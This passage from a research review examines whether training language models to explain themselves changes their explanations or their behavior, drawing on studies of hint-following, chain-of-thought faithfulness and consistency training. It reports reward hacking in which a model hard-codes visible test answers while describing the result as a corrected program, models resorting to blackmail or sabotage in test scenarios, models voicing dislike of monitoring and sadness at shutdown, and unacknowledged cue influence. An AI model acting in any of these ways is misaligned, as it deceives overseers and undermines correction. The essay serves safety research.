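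The lower figure for refusals may partly reflect noise. A judge model decides whether each free-form response is a refusal, so variation in either the sampling or the judge's decisions can make unchanged behavior look different. The original model also almost never switched to refusing when the user description was removed, and the trained model never learned to predict that switch.

Agreement on the disputed prompts could arise in three ways. The explanation may have followed the new behavior, the model may have explained itself wrongly and then begun to behave as it had described, or the new behavior may have been easier to describe. To test the third possibility, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the anchored model's behavior and explanations. The copy predicted the anchored model correctly 78.5 percent of the time, the same score the anchored model had achieved against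 the original. So the new behavior was no easier to learn, and the anchored model described it about ten points better than the copy did. The copy also described its own drifted behavior better than it described the anchored model's behavior.

### When explanations keep up with behavior

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how well the labels match the model's current behavior during training. If most labels still match, the model can reach a low loss by learning to report what it would do, but if many don't, it has to memorize the labels.

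They first varied the anchor's weight, λ, over five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared at a λ of about 0.005, where Behavioral Match also rose sharply. Stronger anchors did not change the gap much, so a weak anchor may be enough. But an anchor keeps the model close to both its original behavior and the labels, so this experiment could not show which mattered.

To separate them, the researchers recalculated the labels from the model's current behavior at every step and replaced a fixed fraction with random wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent of the labels were correct. At 60 percent or below, the explanations stopped matching either model. Behavioral Match with the original stayed near 50 percent throughout, so coupling did not require the model to stay close to its starting point.

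This is less surprising than the main result, because here the correct labels described the current model and taught it what to report. The 70 percent threshold may also depend on the training settings. The experiment used five times the usual learning rate (the size of each update), because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage to the explanations.

Another experiment replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53 percent of questions. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained Qwen's explanations matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent.

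The answers give clearer evidence of whether the behavior or the explanations changed. The trained model matched the original Qwen on about 80 percent of questions and Llama on about 55 percent, regardless of the mix of labels. This suggests that the explanations followed the behavior, at least with an anchor in place. If the labels had pulled behavior toward the explanations, the match with Llama should have risen as Llama supplied more of the labels.

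The Llama result is hard to reconcile with a 70 percent threshold. Coupling persisted when all the labels came from Llama, even though only slightly more than half of them can have agreed with Qwen's behavior. The lower learning rate might explain this. Llama's labels also came from another competent model, so they may have interfered less with Qwen's learning of the task than random errors would. Guo and colleagues nevertheless interpret the experiment as support for their hypothesis, because it shows that the labels need not come from the model being trained.

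Varying the learning rate produced evidence against the hypothesis. As the rate rose, behavior drifted further from the labels, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between the two Explanation Match scores grew from zero at the lowest rate. Both scores fell at high rates, but the score against the original model fell faster. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide for developers, because the runs with the largest gap had some of the least accurate explanations.

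Coupling also depended on adapter rank in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, called adapters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapter's rank determines its size. Behavior drifted at every rank the researchers tested, but coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above, and it increased up to rank 256, the largest they tested. Perhaps coupling requires training to change the model enough that reports come to depend on the computations that produce answers. Guo and colleagues suggest something like this for high learning rates but have not tested it.

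### Explaining behavior the labels never covered

If explanations follow behavior, they should also describe behavior the model learns without explanations. Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense science questions, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained the model on arbitrary answers to them. In the same run, they also trained it to explain the effect of hints, but only on ordinary MMLU questions. The model then explained its behavior correctly on 90.5 percent of the nonsense questions it had seen and 79.8 percent of new ones. A model trained only on the MMLU explanations predicted these answers no better than chance.

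This is the study's strongest evidence that explanations can follow behavior, because the researchers changed the behavior without supplying any explanations for it. But the task is narrow. The model nearly always followed the hint on the new nonsense questions, so the only uncertainty was which arbitrary answer it would have given without the hint. A model can do this task by working out that answer and comparing it with the hint, without detecting that the hint influenced it.

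The effect also held when the researchers added more ordinary training data: user conversations, warm and empathetic replies, general web text, or direct refusals of harmful requests. Each type of data shifted behavior despite the anchor, and the explanations fit the new behavior better than the old. They also predicted the new behavior better than explanations from a model without the extra training. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems fell by about five points in the run with web text.

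### What activation patching adds

Guo and colleagues also looked inside the model. A network computes a set of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token of text. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another to see how far the output moves toward that of the first run. The researchers paired prompts that had the same hint but different effects, so that the hint changed the answer to one question and not the other. They copied activations at one layer and token at a time, first while the model was answering the question and then while it was explaining itself. For each they calculated

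effect = (patched output − output before the patch) / (source output − output before the patch)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's output. Patching each combination of layer and token gives one effect on the answer and one on the explanation. Across these combinations, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the anchored model, 0.527 in the model trained without an anchor and 0.20 in the original model.

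The places that matter most for the answer therefore also matter most for the explanation, and training with an anchor strengthened this overlap. The unanchored model is a more useful comparison than the original model, because it had also learned to explain the original model's behavior to some extent. The original model could barely do the task, so there was little in its explanations that could correlate with anything.

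A high correlation does not show that the explanation depends on the answer. Both prompts begin with the same question and hint, which both tasks need. Even if the model used that text to produce its answer and explanation separately, patching it would change both. Each patch also replaces all the information at a position, so a position could have similar effects on both outputs while carrying different information for each. A stricter test would change only the part of the activations that represents the chosen answer and check whether the explanation changed too.

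A second patching test gave a less clear result. The researchers compared effects on the explanation with effects on the answer the model gives without the hint, which the explanation has to name. The two effects were correlated when the researchers copied activations from a prompt where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, but not in the opposite direction. The strongest effects were about half as large as in the earlier test. This version is noisier because the patched text differs between the two prompts, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why the correlation appeared in only one direction.

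In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report a number from their own internals, such as a particular neuron's activation at a particular word. The reports closely tracked the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often did not reflect the change, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the number from other signals that usually vary with it, which Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*. Training on overwritten values as well as natural ones corrected much of the problem.

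They also looked for introspective coupling and found little. After training, the reports were on average slightly closer to the neuron values recorded before training than to the current ones, though in late layers they were closer to the current values. Tang and colleagues suggest that coupling may be weaker here because reporting neuron values is unlike anything in ordinary text. Their use of LoRA adapters could matter too, since coupling was absent at low ranks in the hint task.

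In one experiment, they made drift impossible by switching the adapter off while the model read a passage and turning it on only for the question about the model's internals. Training therefore could not change how the model processed the passage. The reports tracked natural values about as well as before, but they failed the overwriting test in every layer, and training on overwritten values did not help. For these signals at least, a report that actually depends on the neuron seems to require some change in how the model processes the text. A developer who wants such reports may have to limit drift rather than eliminate it. A small penalty on changes in the model's predictions kept its average score on four standard benchmarks almost unchanged.

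### Learning to act on a description

Shared weights can cause drift in any direction, but training on descriptions of a model can also move its behavior toward them, because language models sometimes act as their training text describes them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, but the model could still answer in German when a prompt asked it to respond as Pangolin without mentioning the language. This is *out-of-context learning*, in which a model applies facts from its training that are absent from the prompt.

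The effect depended on varied wording. Berglund and colleagues wrote 300 paraphrases of each description, and accuracy was about zero when they repeated a single wording instead. Explanation training on freely worded rules, such as the refusal rules in Pres and colleagues' experiment, may therefore carry more risk of behavior drift than training on the fixed template of the hint task.

More recent work found that self-descriptions can have broader effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training ten models on first-person reactions to everyday situations. The reactions fit one of six beliefs but rarely named it. All ten models then moved toward that belief in kinds of response the training had not covered. In four models trained three times each, the shift was between 17.8 and 23.3 percentage points.

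Changes in what a model says about itself don't always change how it acts on practical tasks. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues trained models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, though neither appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative on practical tasks.

Drift from a description may also appear only during later training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a model first learned from descriptions that a fictional chatbot favors words beginning with vowels. It then needed four rounds of training in that style to reach a level that a model without the descriptions reached in seven. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a less desirable effect in a model that had read documents about a character with several behaviors. Fine-tuning the model on one of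 those behaviors brought out another that had stayed largely hidden. A developer who measures drift only immediately after explanation training could miss both effects.

Out-of-context learning does not easily explain the drift in the hint task. The labels there accurately described the original model, so a model that acted on them would have kept its old answers. Wrong or idealized explanations are the greater concern, because acting on them would change behavior. Llama's labels were wrong about Qwen in nearly half of cases, and they did not pull Qwen's answers toward Llama's. However, the anchor would have resisted such a pull, and the template allowed little variety in wording. A better test would be to train on Llama's labels with varied wording and no anchor.

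### Training models to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (2024) offers earlier evidence on whether self-reports track changes in behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behavior, without retraining its predictions. On new prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. The predictions had followed the change, though most were still wrong. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5.

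A model's self-reports can follow its behavior even if it has never trained on self-reports. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. When asked what its first word would be, the model could often name it.

Binder and colleagues also noticed that self-prediction training slightly changed the models' behavior, so they used the trained model's behavior as the target when they compared its predictions with another model's. They also checked that their results did not depend on the trained model's behavior having become less varied.

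In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead treated the original model as a fixed target. Their trained Qwen3-8B described the effect of removing a hint exactly right in 83.4 percent of cases, but its descriptions were scored against the original model's answers. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the explaining model's outputs. If training without an anchor had the same effect as in the later study, their model would have described its former behavior better than its current behavior.

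Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 fictional buyers, each with random preferences about features such as a condo's ceiling height. They used the model's choices to estimate the weight it gave each feature, and asked it to report those weights. Further training on accurate reports for half of the buyers raised the correlation between reported and actual weights for the other half from 0.54 to 0.74. For choices where the researchers had not instilled preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

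The labels in that second stage were the weights the researchers had tried to instill, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the weights the model had learned. Training on these labels could therefore have moved the model's choices closer to the intended preferences. This is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the model was tested on other buyers, whose preferences were not included in the training reports. A general change in how the model chooses could still have contributed. Plunkett and colleagues estimated weights from the model's choices before and after the training on reports, so comparing the two sets directly would show how far the choices moved.

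Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured this kind of movement in four larger models. They fine-tuned each on records of its own behavior and tested how well it predicted its tendency to agree in 40 new categories. They then measured the behavior again and compared the predictions with both the new behavior and the original behavior used as the training target:

| Model | Change in behavior | Difference between the two correlations |
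|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | 0.006 |

When a model's behavior barely changed, its predictions scored about the same against its old and new behavior. For Llama the scores differed considerably, but the paper is inconsistent about which was higher. In the results table, Llama's predictions have a correlation of 0.934 with its new behavior and 0.736 with its old behavior, which would resemble introspective coupling. But according to the text, Llama was partly reporting how it behaved before training. The table's two columns may have been switched, so we can't tell from this result whether reports keep up with behavior when there is no anchor.

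The same training often made behavior more typical of other AI models. On a test of demographic bias, Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behavior from the average behavior of other models. After fine-tuning, these outside predictions improved for three of the four models and got worse for DeepSeek. For Llama, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose by 0.218, while the correlation between outside predictions and behavior rose by 0.126. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore have come from Llama's behavior becoming easier to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama with a version of Binder and colleagues' method, the outside predictions improved about as much as the self-reports.

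## Training that changes behavior on purpose

Guo and colleagues used an anchor to limit changes in behavior, and Blandfort and Pawar saw such changes without trying to cause them. Other researchers change behavior deliberately. Some train a model to base its answer on the reasoning it has just written, so that the reasoning accurately explains the answer. Others train a model to act as it already claims to, or to follow stated rules, as Pres and colleagues did.

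Either kind of training can work without the model learning anything about itself. A model that always answers from its written reasoning doesn't have to detect what swayed it, and once a model stops following a cue, it has no influence from that cue to report.

### Scoring each step

Training on math problems usually rewards a model for a correct final answer. *Process supervision* also scores each step. Uesato and colleagues tried it on math problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed it further in 2023. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) credits the 2022 work with early evidence that rewarding steps can work better than rewarding results alone, and the 2023 work with showing that checking steps keeps errors from compounding.

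A step grader scores only the text, so it gives "20 − 8 = 12" the same score whether the model used the subtraction to reach its answer or already had the answer and wrote a step to match. Process supervision can therefore make the written steps correct, but it can't guarantee that the model uses them.

Akter and colleagues measured how often changing a model's reasoning changes its answer. They took questions that Llama-2-13B had answered correctly, corrupted a step in its reasoning, and had it answer again from the corrupted version. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the answer changed 22.4 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.7 percent of the time after process supervision, which scores the reasoning steps. With process supervision, the model still kept its original answer more than half the time, even though the corrupted reasoning no longer supported it.

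Step scores are also only as reliable as the grader. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 exam questions with cues pointing to wrong answers. In 27.2 percent of its responses, the model followed the cue and produced a coherent argument for the wrong answer. One question asked what would strengthen economic growth, and the right answer was investment tax credits. With a cue toward "a falling stock of capital goods", the model argued that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in more efficient technology. A grader who doesn't know economics might well reward that argument. Chua and colleagues point out that grading for correctness produces consistent reasoning when only one line of reasoning is correct, but many questions allow several.

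The gap between what models write and what they compute may also grow as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with that ability has less need for written steps, even good ones.

### Making the answer depend on the text

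If correct steps aren't enough, a developer can train a model to make its answers depend on its reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) introduced FRODO, an early method of this kind. The paper separates two effects of changing a question. The *indirect effect* is the change in the answer that comes through the reasoning, and the *direct effect* is the change that remains when the reasoning stays the same. A model that relies on its reasoning should show a large indirect effect and a small direct one. In one test, GPT-4 supplied the reasoning for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. That test shows whether a model follows reasoning it is given, but the model may treat its own reasoning differently.

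Akter and colleagues built a training loss on a similar idea and called it *Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization* (CSR). The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. A small editor model then makes a change that should matter, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and a checker confirms that the reasoning was valid before the edit and invalid after it. The model's answer to the same question, given the broken reasoning, enters the loss:

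loss = −log P(correct answer) − λ × KL(answers with original reasoning ‖ answers with broken reasoning)

The first part rewards correct answers. The second, weighted by λ (normally 0.5), rewards the model for changing its answers when an edit breaks its reasoning. Akter and colleagues also trained the editor, rewarding short edits that break the reasoning and shift the answer as far as possible. A model trained against a fixed list of edits could learn to react only to those edits.

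Their main measure is the share of correctly answered questions on which a broken step changes the answer:

| Training | GSM8K (math) | HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | ProofWriter (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4% | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Process supervision | 45.7% | 43.2% | 41.3% |
| Process reward model, which learns to score steps | 52.3% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| CSR | 85.1% | 84.6% | 82.3% |

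CSR reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The abstract reports gains of up to 70 points, but the largest gain in the paper's tables is 62.7 points.

Doi and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can pass an editing test just because its predictions flip easily. Akter and colleagues checked for this by rewording the input without changing its meaning. On biomedical questions, the answer stayed the same 86.2 percent of the time after CSR, compared with 65.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, so the model had not become fragile in general. It may still be too sensitive to edits of the reasoning. About 15 percent of the edits on GSM8K changed text that the answer didn't depend on, and CSR models changed their answers in 47.3 percent of those cases. Such edits shouldn't change the answer, yet Akter and colleagues count this result as too little sensitivity.

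### What a changed answer shows

The loss does not specify how the answer should change. In Akter and colleagues' example, the edit replaces a subtraction that gives 12 with 20 + 8. An ordinary model still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28, which follows from the edited step. But suppose the model originally gave 12 a probability of 90 percent, and 28 and 7 a probability of 5 percent each. Moving 80 percentage points from 12 to 28 produces a divergence of 1.84, and so does moving them to 7. A model could therefore do well by using its reasoning only to detect an error and then giving any other answer, without calculating that answer from the edited step.

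The loss also teaches the model to follow its written steps even when it could have caught a mistake in them. This is a real change in behavior, and not always a good one. The question still implies 12, so a careful solver who saw "20 + 8" would notice the slip and answer 12 anyway. CSR's measure counts that answer as unfaithful. Akter and colleagues report that accuracy held up, but in their accuracy tests the model wrote its own reasoning, which contains fewer planted mistakes.

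The dependence extended to kinds of edits that CSR had not used. After training on arithmetic swaps, breaking a comparison changed the answer 71.4 percent of the time, up from 12.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. After training on swapped names in HotpotQA, changing "before" to "after" and similar words changed the answer 76.8 percent of the time, up from 15.6 percent. The effect was weaker on new datasets. A model trained on GSM8K changed its answer on 51.7 percent of questions in another math dataset, and one trained on ProofWriter did so on 38.7 percent in another logic dataset. These rates are 17 to 19 points higher than without CSR, but the answer still stayed the same in about half or more of the cases.

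A model's answer can also depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't disclose what influenced it. Suppose a teacher's opinion leads a model to write an argument for option C, and the model then picks C because of the argument. Breaking the argument changes the answer, so the model passes CSR's test, even though the argument omits the teacher's opinion. GPT-3.5's coherent arguments for wrong answers could all pass in this way.

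### Rewarding steps that the source supports

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) return to scoring steps, but with a narrower standard. Their method, FaithRL, trains small models to answer questions about a supplied passage. It calls a step faithful if the passage supports it, whether or not the step reflects the model's computation.

A model can answer correctly even when much of its reasoning is poor. On a set of questions about news stories, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave answers that the story supported 67.4 percent of the time. The story supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6 percent of cases, and every sentence on the main path to the answer in 39 percent. Training that rewarded only the final answer improved the answers but made the reasoning worse.

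FaithRL scores the reasoning in two ways:

1. When the final answer is right, a checking model gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.
2. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the trainer cuts the reasoning off just before it and has the model continue again from there. Training then compares the two continuations.

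The sentence scores led models to write sentences that the passage supported but that added nothing, just as Pres and colleagues' models stated the rule "be safe". Nie and colleagues responded by penalizing sentences that repeat the meaning of earlier ones. A sentence that closely matches an earlier one loses 0.2 points, and the penalty grows each time the model returns to the same earlier sentence.

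After training, the share of unsupported sentences in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning fell from 21.0 to 7.5 percent when its answer was right, and from 40.6 to 13.9 percent when it was wrong. A model not used in training judged the sentences, which makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned to score well with the training grader. Most of the benefit came from the second continuations. Without them, the passage supported 67.2 percent of final answers, barely more than before training, compared with 79.8 percent for the full method. Dropping the penalty for empty sentences lowered the full method's figure to 77.9 percent.

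Nie and colleagues did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, so FaithRL's results don't show that the answers depend on the steps. One experiment does suggest that the steps can reveal how a model has misread a passage. When a model had written an unsupported statement but still answered correctly, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions based on that statement, and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59.5 percent of the selected questions, so the typical rate must be lower.

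### Changing what the model learns from

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone. They reward a model only for correct results and change which parts of its output the update learns from. Their aim is for information to travel from the prompt to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, with no shortcut from prompt to answer. They list three requirements, where H is entropy and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

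- *Sufficiency*: H(answer | reasoning) is low, so the reasoning is enough to tell what the answer will be.
- *Completeness*: I(prompt; answer | reasoning) is close to 0, so the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer once the reasoning is known.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They tried four ways of closing the shortcut. The first stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the trainer computes the update. The second lets the model run as usual but blocks the learning signal along that path. The third, CoT Gradient, also leaves the model's output unchanged, but only the positions that hold reasoning contribute directly to the change in the weights. The fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt to make relying on it less useful.

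The simplest test used arithmetic problems that included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75 percent of the time, so a model could score 75 percent by copying it. Under ordinary training, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, learned to follow the professor but seldom wrote the professor's number in its reasoning. All four methods made it write the number much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model noticeably more accurate when the professor was wrong, so the guess had less influence on its answers.

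To check that these weren't just extra words, Jia and colleagues changed the professor's number either in the prompt or in the model's reasoning, and compared how far each change moved the answer:

score = (shift from the reasoning − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the reasoning + shift from the prompt)

A score of 1 means that only the reasoning matters, and −1 means that only the prompt does. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training. It stayed around or above zero with three of the four methods, and the fourth improved it less evenly. Training had not included any of these changes to the number, so this is better evidence of dependence on the reasoning than a test that repeats the training edits. But a score near zero means the prompt still had about as much effect as the reasoning.

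### A shortcut in plain view

The next experiment gave Gemma 3 4B faulty programs to repair and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. The model soon passed nearly all of them, while success on hidden tests leveled off at around 32 percent. The model often wrote a table that returned the expected result for each visible test instead of fixing the program, even though the published example prompt prohibits this. Under ordinary training, the model almost never revealed this in its reasoning. Under three of the four methods it usually did, and a 12-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, but the cheating continued.

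In the published examples, the trained models reveal the shortcut by writing the whole table in their reasoning and then repeating it as the answer. Someone who reads the code will see the trick, but the surrounding sentences are misleading because they introduce the table as a "corrected version" of the program. The reasoning text does affect the answer in these cases, because the model drafts its answer there, but it can do that without explaining what it is doing.

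In their broadest test, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary math problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Models trained with and without CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model disclosed the hints less and less. With CoT Gradient, about 90 percent of the responses that followed a hint contained some sign of it, and the share that openly acknowledged it stayed steady.

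By the standard of the 1,000-prompt example, this is a change in explanations rather than behavior, although nothing rewarded explanations. The change also extends to cues that training never included. The 90 percent figure needs some caution, though. In the arithmetic experiment, a response counted as mentioning the hint if its reasoning contained the hinted number. If the same standard applied here, a response that followed the hint and stated its answer at the end of its reasoning would count automatically, because that answer is the hinted number. The rate of open acknowledgment is better evidence, but it only held steady, which is a more modest result.

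A model can meet all three requirements without disclosing the cue that influenced it, which an auditor would want to know. For example, the model that writes an argument for option C because of a teacher's opinion never mentions the teacher. It still meets the requirements, because its reasoning is enough to predict the answer, the prompt adds nothing once the reasoning is known, and changing the reasoning changes the answer. Routing information through the text ensures that the text carries the cue's effect, but a reader may not be able to tell that the effect came from the cue. So the count of open acknowledgments matters more than the measures of information flow.

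### Removing the influence

The methods so far try to make reasoning and answers fit each other. Chua and colleagues' *bias-augmented consistency training* takes a more direct approach and trains the model not to follow cues. GPT-3.5 first answers a question without a cue and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then add a cue to the question and train the model to give its original response. They don't need correct answers, because the target is the model's own response. The cue points to a randomly chosen option, which is sometimes the right one, so the model doesn't learn to do the opposite of what a user suggests.

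They trained on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested eight others on new datasets. For most cues, the measure is how much more often the model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. A control model had additional training on its own responses to ordinary questions:

| Cue | Before | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
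| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order in which two answers appear | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect clearly spread beyond the trained cue, though unevenly, and the control accounts for 5 of the 16 points of average improvement. Training did not make answers more consistent when questions were reworded. When Chua and colleagues asked the same question in ten ways, the answers varied slightly more after training than before, and the control changed by the same amount.

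This closely matches the case in the 1,000-prompt example where only the behavior changes. The researchers read 1,040 responses that followed cues. Before training, the model mentioned a suggested answer in 4 percent of the cases where it followed one, and after training it never did. It never mentioned most other cues at any stage. Out of 100 questions with a suggested answer, hidden influences fell from about 22 to 3 because the suggestions influenced the model less, not because it admitted more. When the cue was an argument for a wrong answer, its influence remained at 59 points, and the model disclosed it 6 percent of the time.

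In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to larger models, against jailbreaks and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user). The model usually behaves well when someone asks it plainly, so its response to the plain request can serve as the training target. The training cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on one test.

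They also tried to match the model's internal processing instead of its words. This version penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations on the prompt with the cue and the original model's activations on the plain prompt. It worked about as well against sycophancy as matching the words, but much worse against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 38.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 percent when training matched the words. But the model still answered 88.3 percent of harmless requests that merely looked harmful, compared with 75.5 percent when training matched the words.

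The two versions had different effects. In Gemma 3 4B, training the model to give matching responses to the two prompts made its responses more similar but moved its activations further apart. This result gives no reason to think that the cue stopped affecting the model's computation, even though the model would appear to ignore the cue from its responses alone.

Both methods depend on the model responding well to the plain request. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request, because the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues saw a sign of this when accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake.

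### Training on principles and reasons

Researchers can easily add or remove a cue, so they can define the desired behavior as what the model does without it. Broader conduct needs another standard, which developers often write down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticized and revised its own responses using a list of principles, and judgments based on the same principles then served as a training signal. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier constitution for Anthropic's model Claude as a set of explicit principles and guardrails. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a much fuller account of the values and behavior the company intends.

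Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested what kind of training makes a model act on such a document. Their test scenarios gave Claude a goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option:

| Training examples | Unethical actions |
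|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it behaves well and discusses its ethics | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as many | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because the model never faces a dilemma or takes an action in them. They also achieved the result with about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions.

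The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison changes more than the reasons given in the responses. The researchers gave the model extra instructions to make its responses discuss ethics. For the advice, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of the constitution, which could have improved the advice as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would keep each action fixed and vary only the explanation.

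Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user sees, and the models in these experiments had their separate thinking stage switched off. So the training changed both the reasons the model gave and the way it acted. None of these figures shows whether the model acts well because of the reasons it gives. It could have learned the conduct and the explanations as two parts of one character.

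Training a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably also cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In other experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that teaching a model the content of its specification improves how it generalizes from later alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a model might memorize such a document without adopting it.

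### How far the new conduct extends

In the same study, training on examples that closely resembled the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The model trained on advice did better in the audits, so some training does carry over to other situations.

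Seven months later, Lindsey gives a more pessimistic summary, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from the same company, are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues searched through many datasets for the ones that transferred best, while Lindsey describes what tends to happen. A developer who trains on principles without a similar search should probably expect the poor generalization Lindsey describes.

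Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. If good conduct depends partly on the name Claude, a statement of Claude's principles will be a poor guide to how the model behaves when a business deploys it under another name.

### Is a change in behavior a fault?

Many of these researchers would say that changing behavior is the goal, since people oversee AI systems to make them behave well. A model that follows its published principles is also easier to oversee, because outsiders can read the principles and know what to expect. Chua and colleagues argue that such a model is also more faithful, because they judge faithfulness by simulatability. If the model stops following a cue, an explanation that never mentioned the cue becomes a better guide to the model's behavior, even though the explanation hasn't changed.

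The argument holds for inputs where the behavior really has changed, but critics can reply that nobody knows how far the change extends. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because such cases "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without doing much about misalignment in general. The model becomes safe on the test, so the test can no longer be used to detect misalignment elsewhere. Defenders can point to cases where the effect of training did spread. Training on advice improved conduct in agentic tasks, and training on one cue reduced the effect of seven others by more than the control did. The spread was partial in every case, though, and hard to predict. Chua and colleagues found no clear pattern in which cues improved. A developer who trains this way would need to set aside some tests and never train on anything like them.

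Another worry, which Pres and colleagues raised, is that rewarding consistency will favor behavior that is easy to describe and remove behavior that isn't. CSR could do this, because it penalizes a model for giving the right answer when its written reasoning has gone wrong. A doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why would be penalized under the same rule. The measured losses in accuracy are small. CSR lowered accuracy by less than a point, and consistency training lowered GPT-3.5's from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, no worse than the control. But exam questions are a weak test of this worry, as they were in Pres and colleagues' experiment. Some loss might still be acceptable when someone has to review each decision, because a slightly worse answer with reasons they can check may be more useful than a better one without them.

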